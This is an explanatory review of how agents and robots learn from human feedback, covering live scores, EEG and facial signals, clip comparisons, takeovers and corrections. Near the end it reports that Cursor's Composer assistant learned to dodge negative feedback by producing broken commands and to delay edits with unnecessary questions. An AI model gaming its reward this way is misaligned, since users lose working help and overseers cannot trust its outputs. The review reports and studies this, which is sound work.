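A less annoying way to keep people involved is to show them something useful. In the online Tetris study, which Li and colleagues first presented in 2013, some trainers saw a bar graph above the game. For one group it showed how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. For another it showed the agent's uncertainty about each move. The researchers recruited 70 people and analysed the results for 51:

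| | Ordinary interface | Score graph | Uncertainty graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Training time | 1 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Pieces placed during training | 1 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Button presses | 1 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Lines per game after training | 927 | 1,242 | 645 |

The middle three rows are multiples of the figure for the ordinary interface. Both graphs significantly increased the number of button presses, but neither made a significant difference to the final scores (p = 0.27 for the score graph and 0.24 for the uncertainty graph). Li and colleagues write that performance increased with the score graph and worsened with the uncertainty graph. The differences were in those directions, but with fewer than 20 people in each group they could easily be due to chance.

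People who saw the score graph seem to have mostly watched their agents play. Their agents placed 5.7 times as many pieces but received only 1.7 times as many button presses, or about 70 per cent less feedback per piece. The agents improved mainly during roughly their first 400 moves, so much of the extra training came too late to help.

The uncertainty graph had a flaw that may explain the lower scores. To calculate uncertainty, the program measured how different the current board was from the three most similar boards on which the trainer had given feedback. Any feedback therefore reduced the uncertainty, whether it was positive or negative, right or wrong. A trainer could shorten the graph's bars without judging the move.

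Li and colleagues tested this explanation by simulation. They took the recorded feedback from people who used the ordinary interface and added random presses to a quarter of the moves on which those people had given no feedback. The agents' final scores and average uncertainty then came close to those of the group that saw the uncertainty graph. This shows that meaningless presses could have caused the lower scores, but not that people were pressing at random. Later in training, adding random presses to half of those moves matched the uncertainty figures better, so trainers may have become more distracted once their agents stopped improving.

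### Competing with other trainers

Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2017) also tried competition. In *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward*, they studied 85 people, some of whom saw a leaderboard comparing their agents with other trainers'. The leaderboard substantially increased engagement and improved the agents' performance. When the system also messaged people about how their agent compared with others, more of them trained for longer, and the agents learned more.

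The museum study found much weaker effects. Visitors took part in groups of up to four, usually family or friends, and some saw a leaderboard of their own group. Those who did gave slightly more feedback than visitors who saw only their own agent's scores (p = 0.05, with a small effect size of 0.10). Their agents also did slightly better, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.30). Results were similar among visitors who had also been told to use facial expressions (p = 0.15 for feedback and p = 0.21 for performance).

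The time limit may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since a leaderboard can't lengthen training when sessions end after 15 minutes. Visitors also had their families in the room, which may have motivated them enough without a leaderboard.

A leaderboard or score graph needs a program that can score the agent, which may not exist for the tasks where human reward is most useful. If the trainer is teaching Mario to collect mushrooms, a leaderboard based on the game's points would push them back towards teaching him to run right. The uncertainty graph doesn't need a score, but it should reward only sincere feedback. For example, a "no opinion" button could also shorten the bars, so that trainers have no reason to invent a judgement.

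### How much feedback does a robot need?

More feedback is worth the effort only in tasks where the agent can use it. Stahlhut (2015) studied a learner that could ask a teacher whether its last action had been good. If the answer was no, it undid the action and tried another. This sped up learning significantly in tasks with two or three degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), but didn't speed it up in a simple task with only one.

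A learner with only one way to move can probably find the right action quickly by trial and error. With three ways to move, there are many more wrong combinations, and a teacher can keep the learner from following up a bad one. Part of the benefit came from undoing mistakes, as it did with Sophie, so the result doesn't show how much a score alone would help.

Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) studied robot arms of different complexity in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. They concluded that no single feedback frequency is best, and that the frequency should change as the robot gets better at the task. If so, a decline in feedback isn't necessarily harmful. A designer would need to know whether the trainer's feedback falls faster than the robot's need for it, and can't learn that just by counting presses.

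### Combining trainers who disagree

If individual trainers are unreliable, a designer can combine several of them. The simplest way is to put all their scores together and train one model to predict them, but this works badly if people use the scale differently. Suppose three trainers score two clips of an agent's behaviour:

| | Clip A | Clip B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | A |
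| Trainer 2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | A |
| Trainer 3 | −0.5 | 0.8 | B |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.47 | B |

Two of the three prefer clip A, but clip B has the higher average because the third trainer uses more extreme scores.

*Pref-GUIDE* instead combines the trainers' judgements by voting. It converts each person's scores into comparisons between moments no more than five seconds apart, treating two scores as a tie if they differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, and trains a separate model on each person's comparisons. All 50 models then vote on pairs of clips, including clips from other people's sessions, and the share of votes becomes the label. In the example, clip A would get two of the three votes, so the label would be about 0.67 in favour of A.

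In the two maze games, this worked better than either training one model on everyone's data or recording only which clip won the vote. In Bowling, the single model did better. In both maze games, agents trained by voting also beat agents trained on an expert-written reward, which were supposed to be GUIDE's upper limit.

Correcting for each trainer's changing standards was not enough to beat GUIDE consistently. When Pref-GUIDE used each trainer's model separately, it beat GUIDE in all three games for the 15 people with the best cognitive test scores, but with all 50 people it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Voting across trainers' models worked about equally well with the top 15 and with all 50.

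In the votes, the top 15 and bottom 15 trainers agreed with the majority almost equally often about which clip was better. Each group made up 30 per cent of the trainers. The top 15 cast between 29.9 and 31.0 per cent of the winning votes, depending on the game, and the bottom 15 cast between 29.0 and 30.0 per cent. People with high test scores may therefore train better agents because they respond faster or more consistently during live training, rather than because they judge behaviour better. This evidence is indirect, since the votes came from models of the trainers and the majority isn't always right.

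Voting makes sense when people disagree because some are making mistakes, but when they want different things, it gives the majority what it wants. A vote among Cobot's users, for example, would have hidden User M's love of roll calls. Voting also ignores how strongly people feel. The third trainer in the example may have given clip A a low score because the robot nearly hit someone, a danger the other two missed.

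### Who is missing from the studies?

Most participants in these studies were easy to recruit. Knox and colleagues used undergraduates. Li and colleagues found their online trainers through email, Facebook, flyers and posters, and of the 38 who completed the questionnaire, 24 came from the Netherlands, China or Austria. The trainers in the science museum study were from families who had chosen to visit. Newer studies haven't widened the range much. Pref-GUIDE, published in 2025, reused the scores from GUIDE's 50 participants, and the 2025 study of cute and plain robots had only 14.

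Researchers also excluded some of the least engaged people. Knox and colleagues removed nine trainers from the misbehaviour experiment for giving hardly any feedback and six for stopping too early, along with anyone matched to them. Li and colleagues removed 19 of their 70 recruits, some of whom had registered but never started. There were practical reasons for this, since a person who never trained an agent has no agent to analyse. But the remaining trainers were more persistent than the full group who signed up, so the studies probably underestimate how quickly ordinary users would give up.

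The museum study excluded three people because they had never played Super Mario Bros and couldn't judge what Mario was doing. That was reasonable for a study of TAMER, which assumes a competent judge, but someone with a new household robot could also be unable to judge what it was doing. None of these studies focused on older people or people with disabilities, who might benefit most from a robot they could train themselves but might find rapid button presses difficult.

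The sessions were also short. Knox and Stone told their first Tetris trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training, and GUIDE's participants gave feedback for 10 minutes per game. The online Tetris trainers had a week, but they could stop at any time. These studies can't show how well a person would judge a robot's actions three hours into a working day, when fatigue would matter most.

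## Can reward be read without asking for it? Brain signals and facial expressions

Pressing a button takes effort, and the press arrives after the action it refers to. But people also react to a robot's mistakes involuntarily. They frown or shake their heads, and their brain activity changes within half a second. If a program could read these reactions as reward, the trainer would only have to watch. *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning* describes one such brain signal as feedback with "no extra mental load". *Evaluating robotic actions* makes a similar argument for surgical robots, because labeling a robot's actions adds to surgeons' already heavy workload.

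### How a brain signal becomes a reward

The *error-related potential* is a brief change in scalp voltage that occurs when a person notices a mistake. Researchers record it by *electroencephalography* (EEG), using a cap of electrodes. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) describes its shape when a machine makes the mistake. Compared with the recording after a correct action, the voltage peaks at about 200 milliseconds, dips at about 250 and peaks again at about 320. The shortest of Hockley's average response times was 540 milliseconds, so the brain usually responds well before the person can respond with a finger.

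A program needs training to find this pattern in a single noisy recording:

1. The experimenters have a robot make some deliberate mistakes while a person watches and a computer records the EEG.
2. The program filters the recording and cuts out a short stretch after each action, for example the first 0.8 seconds.
3. It trains a classifier on these stretches, each with the label "right" or "wrong".
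4. While an agent learns, the classifier takes each new stretch and outputs p, the probability that the person saw a mistake.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, turn p into a reward and add it to the task reward, r:

total reward = r + α (0.5 − p)

The weight α sets how much the brain signal counts. With α = 0.3, the agent's reward falls by 0.12 when a mistake is probable (p = 0.9), rises by 0.12 when a mistake is unlikely (p = 0.1), and stays the same when the reading is uncertain (p = 0.5).

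### Robot arms trained on old recordings

Four months before Kim, Shin and Jang's study appeared in November 2025, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) reported a similar experiment. In both, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it past obstacles to a goal. The basic task reward was sparse, covering only success and collisions.

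The EEG came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier experiment. The program replayed their recordings to the classifier during training, so nobody watched either arm as it learned.

| | July 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 150,000 | 250,000 |
| Reward from the brain signal | 1 − p | 0.5 − p |
| Success rate, sparse reward alone | 0.00 | 0.22 |
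| Success rate, brain signal added | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Success rate, detailed hand-written reward | 0.54 | Not tested |
| Best weight on the brain signal | 0.7 (of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7) | 0.3 (of 0.1 to 0.5) |

In the July study, the classifier was typically right 70 to 90 per cent of the time on people whose recordings it hadn't trained on, though for some it did only slightly better than chance. The brain signal worked better than the sparse reward for all 12 people, and for a few it also beat the hand-written reward. The November paper gives no accuracy figures but reports faster learning for nearly all 12. Kim's (2025) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, presents the July experiment again with the same figures, so it isn't a third result.

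In the November study, a weight of 0.5 cut the success rate to 0.14, below that of the sparse reward alone, whereas in the July study the largest weight worked best. The different reward formulas probably don't explain this, because if every episode lasts the same number of steps, an extra 0.5 per step adds the same total whatever the arm does. A designer would therefore have to find the right weight again for each task.

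The November results also varied widely. The success rate of 0.37 has a standard deviation of 0.45, close to the largest possible for that average, so most results were near total success or total failure. Kim and colleagues say that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but their table shows more collisions at weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 than with the sparse reward.

A more basic problem is that neither paper explains how the program chose which recording to replay after each movement, though both describe the recordings as aligned in time with the arm's actions. If the program replayed a reaction to an error whenever the arm made a mistake, a programmer's rule was identifying the mistakes and the EEG only added realistic noise. If it replayed the recordings in their original order, the reward was unrelated to what the arm did. The results don't show in either case that people's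 reactions to this arm could teach it.

### Learning from people who are watching

Other researchers have trained robots on live EEG. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) used people's error signals to teach three prosthetic devices to reach several targets.

*Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017) used the brain signal as the only reward. A person made one of three hand gestures, and a robot arm had to learn whether each gesture meant left, right or forward. Seven people taught a simulated arm and seven taught a real one. On average the real arm chose the correct movement in 92 per cent of its 60 attempts. The program had already practised on another person's gestures with perfect simulated feedback. One person also taught the simulated arm without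 this earlier practice, and learning was still stable.

The classifier's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on wrong actions and on right ones, averaged about 90 per cent on both arms. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because only 11 per cent of the actions in the calibration stage were wrong, so a classifier that never reported a mistake would have been right 89 per cent of the time. With the real arm, the classifier caught every mistake for five people but only about half for the other two. Each of these figures is based on only four to seven mistakes, because the arm learned quickly.

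In *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (2019), Akinola, Wang and colleagues set a harder task and got much less accurate readings. Seven people watched a simulated wheeled robot find its way around obstacles, taking one action every 1.5 seconds. After 20 minutes of calibration, each person watched for another 25 minutes, which gave the program about 1,000 verdicts.

The program learned from these verdicts as TAMER does. The resulting policy then guided a second agent that learned from task reward. The policy controlled 80 per cent of that agent's episodes at first, and its share fell to zero by halfway through training. The guidance worked for the five people whose classifiers were right 60 to 67 per cent of the time, but not for the two whose classifiers were right 56 and 57 per cent of the time. Without guidance, the agent failed to learn the task from its sparse reward.

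This is better evidence than the replayed recordings, though the robot always had the same goal and started from almost the same place. Calibration also required a route-planning program that could already supply the right action at every step. The researchers suggest calibrating on a simpler task, where correct answers are easier to obtain. A follow-up, *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning* (2020), applied brain feedback to a three-dimensional reaching task with an obstacle and aimed to reduce the feedback needed.

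### Why most alarms can be false

A classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time sounds reliable, but most of its alarms may be false. Suppose that 10 per cent of a robot's actions are wrong, and the classifier is right 80 per cent of the time on both wrong and right actions. Out of 1,000 actions:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Right actions | 180 | 720 | 900 |
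| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 alarms, or 31 per cent, are true. This share falls as the robot improves, to about 8 per cent when 2 per cent of its actions are wrong.

If the robot undid an action after every alarm, it would undo 180 right actions to correct 80 wrong ones. According to *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022), more researchers have worked on correcting errors than on learning from them. Yet learning can tolerate more noise, because the agent can average many signals. If an alarm counts as −1 and no alarm as +1, a right action receives +0.6 on average and a wrong one −0.6, so the agent can tell them apart by trying each several times.

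With a 60 per cent accurate classifier, the averages shrink to +0.2 and −0.2, and the agent needs about 13 times as many verdicts to separate them equally well. At 55 per cent, it needs about four times as many as at 60 per cent. Chavarriaga and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can still find the best policy from noisy rewards if the classifier does better than chance. This is true in the long run, but a person will watch only for a limited time. Akinola and colleagues also tested simulated feedback and found that it helped at 60 and 70 per cent accuracy but not reliably at 55, which fits the results from their seven participants.

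Missed mistakes can do more harm than false alarms. In the 2017 gesture experiment, the reward was 0 if the classifier detected an error and 1 if it didn't. A missed mistake therefore gave the wrong movement the full reward, while a false alarm only withheld a reward. With the real arm, the arm made more mistakes for people whose classifiers missed more of them. Kim and colleagues had anticipated this, so their program gave the reward only if two overlapping stretches of EEG both showed no error.

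Averaging removes random mistakes, but not consistent ones. If a person's brain reacts every time a robot takes an unusual but correct route, more data will make the agent more certain that the route is wrong.

### Learning from faces

A camera is much easier to use than an EEG cap. Earlier systems that learned from facial expressions, including Li and colleagues' extension of TAMER, relied on people deliberately using their faces to teach. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead studied reactions from people who weren't trying to teach.

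Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi on a grid. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock or $5 for a parked car. The participants kept the profits, so they had a reason to care, and they received their money in poker chips to make gains and losses feel more real. The taxi sometimes changed its plans at random because the researchers thought surprising people would provoke more reactions.

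Software extracted movements of the head and facial muscles from the videos, and a neural network learned to predict which of the three events had just happened. The network didn't receive the taxi's position or action, so the researchers could try it on other tasks. As reactions come in, a program uses the network's predictions to update the probability of each possible ranking of passenger, roadblock and parked car. The agent acts on the most probable ranking.

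On recordings the network hadn't seen from the same 17 people, the rankings were significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024). This isn't easy for people either. When six of the researchers tried to infer the ranking from the videos, only one did significantly better than chance. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi earned more than a random policy would have in nine sessions, and in seven the program ended up favouring a ranking that led to the best behaviour. That is encouraging for a small dataset, but the program had only six rankings to choose from.

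The network also transferred to a robot sorting cans for recycling. When the researchers averaged its scores across 14 viewers, the order of eight recorded robot movements agreed fairly well with the true order.

In the experiment's recordings, smiles were hardly more common around good events than bad ones, although several earlier systems had treated a smile as approval. People also smile from amusement and frustration. Contrary to another common assumption, facial reactions were no faster than button presses. They tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, a wider range than almost all of the credit windows that designers use for key presses.

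In 2025, Kim and colleagues cited EMPATHIC as an earlier example of implicit feedback and used brain signals for the same purpose. EEG gives more precise timing, but the program has to look for the reaction at the right time. That is easy when a robot pauses between steps, but much harder when it moves continuously and each viewer notices the mistake at a different moment.

### What an involuntary reaction leaves out

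The error-related potential signals only errors, so programs treat its absence as approval, but it is also absent when the person looks away. Because the signal depends on attention, it takes more effort than its advocates suggest. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews 13 studies, one of which found that boredom weakened the signal and another that mental arithmetic did. A program may therefore mistake a person's boredom for approval, which is a different problem from the less frequent feedback that a bored trainer gives with a button.

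These systems also capture little about how bad a mistake was. A p of 0.95 means the classifier is confident, not that the mistake was serious. Brain signals may carry some of this information, since Chavarriaga and colleagues report that the response to a person's own errors varies with how important the error is. But a classifier trained only on the labels "right" and "wrong" doesn't learn to measure severity. In the taxi experiment, facial reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 also looked much alike.

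The trainer also can't use an involuntary reaction deliberately. Even the hugs that Cobot counted as reward were voluntary. A trainer with a button can shape behavior by rewarding a clumsy first attempt, but when the reward is read from brain signals, the trainer can't decide to encourage the robot if their brain registers an error.

The hardest distinction is between surprise and disapproval. Chavarriaga and colleagues review evidence linking the signal to outcomes that differ from what a person expected. The signal still appeared, though more weakly, when 40 or 50 per cent of actions were wrong, so it isn't only a response to rare events. But most of the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues review staged mistakes in only 20 to 35 per cent of trials, so a mistake was usually also a surprise. A classifier trained on such data might punish the agent for a clever shortcut that the trainer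 hadn't thought of. Researchers could test this with a robot that makes unexpected good moves and predictable bad ones.

If expectations do affect the signal this much, the signal fits COACH's interpretation of human reward better than TAMER's. A person who has seen the same mistake ten times may react less to the eleventh, and a program that treats each reaction as a fixed label would then rate the action more highly.

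### Consent

Cui and colleagues told participants only that their reactions were "being recorded for research purposes", not how the reactions would be used. Participants agreed to the recording, and the researchers debriefed them afterwards. A full explanation beforehand might have led people to perform for the camera, which the experiment was meant to avoid.

Outside a laboratory, a company could record people's reactions without asking. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to record reactions to advertisements or political messages, infer people's beliefs on sensitive subjects, and make the messages more persuasive. People can decline to press a button, but they have much less control over a frown and almost none over an error-related potential, which Kim and colleagues note can occur without their awareness.

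Telling people that a robot learns from their reactions creates a different risk, because they can then fake those reactions. Cui and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot learning to move through busy corridors without getting in the way. By faking facial expressions, someone could teach it behavior that harms everyone else there.

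## Is a live score the best use of a trainer's time?

Programs that read faces or brain signals are meant to save the trainer effort. But a trainer who is willing to make an effort could spend the time comparing recorded clips, telling a robot which way to adjust its movements, or taking over the controls, rather than pressing a reward button.

The case for live scores is strongest when the trainer can't do the task well, as with the Deep TAMER agents that learned to bowl better than their trainers. Live scoring also works without a simulator, because the agent learns from what it is currently doing. A score can change the agent's next action, so the trainer soon sees whether the agent has learned the wrong thing and can give another score.

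Another important advantage of live feedback is that the trainer can respond to what the agent has just learned. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), one Pong agent trained only on feedback collected beforehand learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played endless rallies. But feedback doesn't have to be live to prevent this. The researchers usually kept asking people about new clips as the agent improved.

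### Choosing between two clips

Christiano and colleagues describe TAMER as an earlier system that also learned a reward function from people, but in much simpler settings. Their own system learned from comparisons instead of live scores. Contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one in which better things happened, or answered "tie" or "can't tell".

The model predicts a reward for every step of a clip and adds them up. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

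P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With totals of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first clip is 73 per cent. If the person chooses the second clip, training lowers the first total and raises the second. Adding 5 to both totals leaves the probability at 73 per cent, so a trainer's general generosity doesn't affect the model. With live scores, the same generosity can create a positive circuit.

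TAMER's agent ignores future reward, while Christiano and colleagues' agent maximises total reward, with a discount factor of 0.99 in the Atari games. Knox and Stone had found that planning ahead on human reward often fails in tasks that end. Christiano and colleagues removed the endings from their tasks because an ending can reveal to the agent how well it did. This probably also helped protect their agents from positive circuits, though they didn't test it.

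This method requires a lot of practice. Each Atari agent played for 50 million steps, which would take about 39 days to watch at the speed of the clips shown to contractors. The contractors made 5,500 comparisons for each agent, so they saw at most about half a per cent of its play. A live trainer couldn't watch for 39 days, and few physical robots could practise for that long. A simulator running 16 copies of the game completed the 50 million steps in about a day.

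After only 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. One learned to backflip, a task with no reward function, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made in under an hour. The Atari agents improved at most games, but the one playing Qbert never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human feedback on the standard tasks comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

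It is less clear that comparisons are better than scores. The researchers tested this with a program that gave the exact total reward for each clip. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. On Atari, neither method was consistently better. People were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, but the researchers didn't test live scoring.

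*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a score of 0.6 as meaning that the clip's reward equals 0.6. It treats a comparison as meaning only that one clip's reward is at least as high as the other's, a weaker assumption that can still hold when the trainer's standards change.

### Making comparisons out of live scores

*Pref-GUIDE* combines the two approaches by turning *GUIDE*'s live scores into comparisons between nearby moments. Each score belongs to a clip of three images and the agent's actions. The program compares every pair among ten consecutive clips, which cover five seconds and give 45 comparisons. It then moves forward one clip and repeats. Each trainer's reward model learns from these comparisons with the formula Christiano and colleagues used, before the models vote.

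Suppose that in the first minute a trainer gives an agent 0.8 for exploring a maze and 0.3 for standing still. By the ninth minute the trainer expects more, and gives the same behaviors 0.1 and −0.5. A model trained on the raw scores would learn that standing still early on was better than exploring later, even though the trainer scored exploring higher both times.

A ten-minute session produces about 1,200 scores and almost 10,800 different pairs. The pairs contain no more human judgement than the scores, but they leave out the part of the scores that changes over time.

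Trainers scored similar moments very differently, which is evidence for drift. When the researchers used a pretrained image encoder to arrange clips by appearance, they found no clear relationship between a clip's appearance and its score for most of the 50 trainers.

Changing standards would explain this, but so could a trainer's wish for the agent to explore. Three images don't show where the agent has already been, so the trainer might praise the first visit to a corridor and punish the second while applying the same standards. In either case, the raw score isn't the fixed label for the program's input that TAMER assumes it is.

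Agents performed worse when the program compared clips from the whole session instead of from short windows, or when it didn't count nearly equal scores as ties. The improvement over *GUIDE* took no more of the trainers' time. But *Pref-GUIDE* didn't include a group of people who compared clips directly, so it shows a better way to use live scores without showing that they are worth collecting.

### Taking over too late

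A takeover shows the robot what to do, which a score can't. But if the supervisor takes over late, the demonstration doesn't show how to correct the original mistake. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a robot drifts off its path, and the supervisor takes control just before the robot hits a tree. The robot sees how to avoid a tree at the last moment, but not how to correct the drift.

They measured the harm from delayed takeovers on a simulated humanoid, with a program as the supervisor. The robot learned by HG-DAgger, a standard method for copying a supervisor's actions. With the same amount of data, its average reward was 4,165 when takeovers were prompt, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones.

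Their remedy, published in October 2026, asks the supervisor to rate each takeover afterwards on a scale from 1 (the robot had made a minor mistake) to 4 (it was too late to prevent failure). The program then compares short stretches of driving, and counts a stretch that led to a takeover as worse than one that didn't if the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the stretch that led to the takeover. If even a tolerant supervisor stepped in, the robot's mistakes must have added up to more than a stricter supervisor tolerated.

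The program uses these comparisons to learn a cost for each state-action pair. The robot copies the supervisor during takeovers and tries to keep the cost low at all other times, including just before a takeover.

Human supervisors tested this in three simulated driving tasks. The table shows how often the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side:

| Task | HG-DAgger | Cost learned from clip comparisons | Cost learned from takeover timing |
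|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 83% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 32% | 24% |
| Intersection | 45% | 46% | 40% |

The highway result is impressive, but it took more than 2,200 takeovers. The new method also learned from extra drives that nobody supervised. Without them, its failure rate was 50 per cent, still far below the others. The supervisors' own ratings also helped, as the rate was 58 per cent when the program used its planned level of delay instead.

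There were at least as many clip comparisons as takeovers, but the researchers didn't match the time people spent on each. They also don't say how many people supervised the cars.

Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm and found more evidence that the timing of a takeover is informative. One model, which assumed that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in, was especially good at predicting when the next takeover would come. Another, which compared the correction with what the robot had planned, was especially good at inferring the goal. Wang didn't use either model to train a robot. If the approach works for training, a takeover would supply both a demonstration and a live judgement of what came before it.

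### "More to the left"

A trainer who can't demonstrate the right action may still know which way the robot should adjust. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict corrections such as "more to the left". The program applies the predicted correction to the agent's chosen action, then repeats this until the action hardly changes. Early in training, the agent takes the corrected action in every second episode, which leads it to useful experiences sooner. The agent still learns from a task reward.

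With simulated trainers, scores of "right" or "wrong" took five times as many labels as relative corrections to give the same benefit in a billiards game, and almost ten times as many for a four-legged robot finding its way around obstacles. Demonstrations were more efficient still for the robot, at 50 to 100 labels compared with 350 to 500 corrections, but were no more efficient than corrections in billiards.

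These figures probably exaggerate the disadvantage of live scores. In billiards, a shot counted as right only if its direction was within 5 degrees of the correct one. A random shot would fail that test about 97 per cent of the time, so most scores on random shots would give the agent very little information. A TAMER trainer, however, scores an agent that is already improving, and can praise a near miss.

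Fewer labels also don't necessarily mean less work. The researchers themselves gave 500 corrections in just under 40 minutes, or about 750 an hour. Deep TAMER's trainers gave about 1,000 signals in 15 minutes, or 4,000 an hour. If one correction is worth five scores, an hour of corrections is worth 3,750 scores, and the two methods are nearly equal. If it is worth ten, an hour of corrections is worth almost twice as much as an hour of scoring. This is a rough calculation because the tasks were different, and Deep COACH's trainers gave signals far less often. Christiano's contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per answer, so they made between 720 and 1,200 comparisons an hour.

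Relative corrections are also good for small repairs. When Schiavi and colleagues rotated the walking robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93 to 72 per cent, and 500 corrections raised it to 82. Corrections didn't help in a building very different from the training environment, where the robot needed larger changes. Relative corrections also require actions that lie on some kind of scale, so a trainer can use "more to the left" to correct steering but can't correct Cobot's choice of remark this way.

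### What robot researchers use now

Recent robot-learning papers that involve a person during training mostly rely on takeovers. In *EXPO-FT* (2026), the robot first learns from demonstrations until it succeeds about 40 per cent of the time, then practises while an operator stands ready to correct individual actions. *RL Token* (2026) stores human takeovers together with the robot's own experience. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses takeovers to guide changes to the policy. These three papers are only examples from the field, but none of them uses live scores.

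One reason is that many of these robots start with a large pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They can already do much of the task but fail at a few delicate moments. *BEE* (2026) describes errors of a few millimetres that undo all earlier progress, and calls human corrections essential because free exploration is impractical on a real robot. Such a robot could learn from a reward of −1 that its grip was wrong, but not where to move its fingers. Timing the reward is also harder, since the model in *RL Token* produces 50 actions per second.

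A few corrections can help a lot. *OopsieRecover* (2026) combined takeovers with spoken or written explanations and used five to eight corrections per task. With this method, real robots completed 61.0 per cent of the task on average, compared with 35.1 per cent for the next-best method.

But takeovers aren't always good demonstrations. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote control supervised simulated robots and tended to step in when progress stalled. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, depending on the case. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats takeovers of a humanoid robot as data of mixed quality.

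One way to improve them is to let the robot keep some control. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mixes the person's action with the robot's, and gives the person more weight when the two disagree, the robot is unsure or the person pushes hard. On two real tasks, robots trained this way by experienced operators succeeded at least 30 percentage points more often than those trained with HG-DAgger. Fourteen novices also collected data faster, but the robots gained less from it.

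Researchers also use large pretrained models to score robots. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 such methods and tests 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best models ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones. Their moment-by-moment scores were less reliable, because they followed how far along the attempt was more closely than what the robot had achieved. None of the models signalled when the camera had missed the decisive view. A person might still be useful for noticing when a robot puts an object down correctly and then knocks it over, but the study didn't compare the models with live trainers.

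### Assistants that learn from their users

Live reactions have a practical use in software. Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) describes how the company trains its coding assistant, Composer, on users' responses. Cursor gives users the latest version, converts their responses into reward, and releases an improved version as often as every five hours. It earlier used the technique for Tab, which suggests code as people type. Cursor reports that a new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate.

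This is closer to Cobot than to TAMER. The reward comes from many people who are trying to get something done rather than teach. A user who complains is unlikely to see any effect in the same conversation. But giving this feedback takes users no extra time, so even a weak signal can be worth collecting.

According to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev, users of Composer kept 2.28 per cent more of its edits and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the old problem with maximising human reward also returned. The model learned to avoid negative reward by producing broken commands, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

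A user's reply often contains more than approval or disapproval. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) reduces each reaction from a simulated user to −1, 0 or +1 and applies that score to what the agent did just before. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the content of the reply instead. If a user objects that they asked for only a yes or no, the program calculates how likely each word of its earlier answer would have been if it had already seen the objection. It then discourages the words that became less likely, so the complaint works more like a correction than a score.

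### An hour with each method

The best choice depends on what the trainer can do and on how the agent can practise:

| Input | When it has the advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Live scores | The trainer can judge the task but not do it, and there is no simulator | The trainer must watch all the time, and each score says little |
| Clip comparisons | A simulator provides cheap practice, and a short clip shows which behaviour is better | The agent needs far more practice |
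| Relative corrections | The trainer knows which way to adjust an action but not by how much | They don't suit large changes of strategy |
| Takeovers | The robot mostly works, and the trainer can control it | They require skill and constant attention |

None of these studies gave trainers equal time with all four methods. An experiment could randomly assign each trainer to one method for an hour, including instructions, practice and waiting for robot resets. Every agent would start with the same policy. A fifth group would give live scores that the program converts into comparisons, which would separate the value of the scores from the way the program interprets them.

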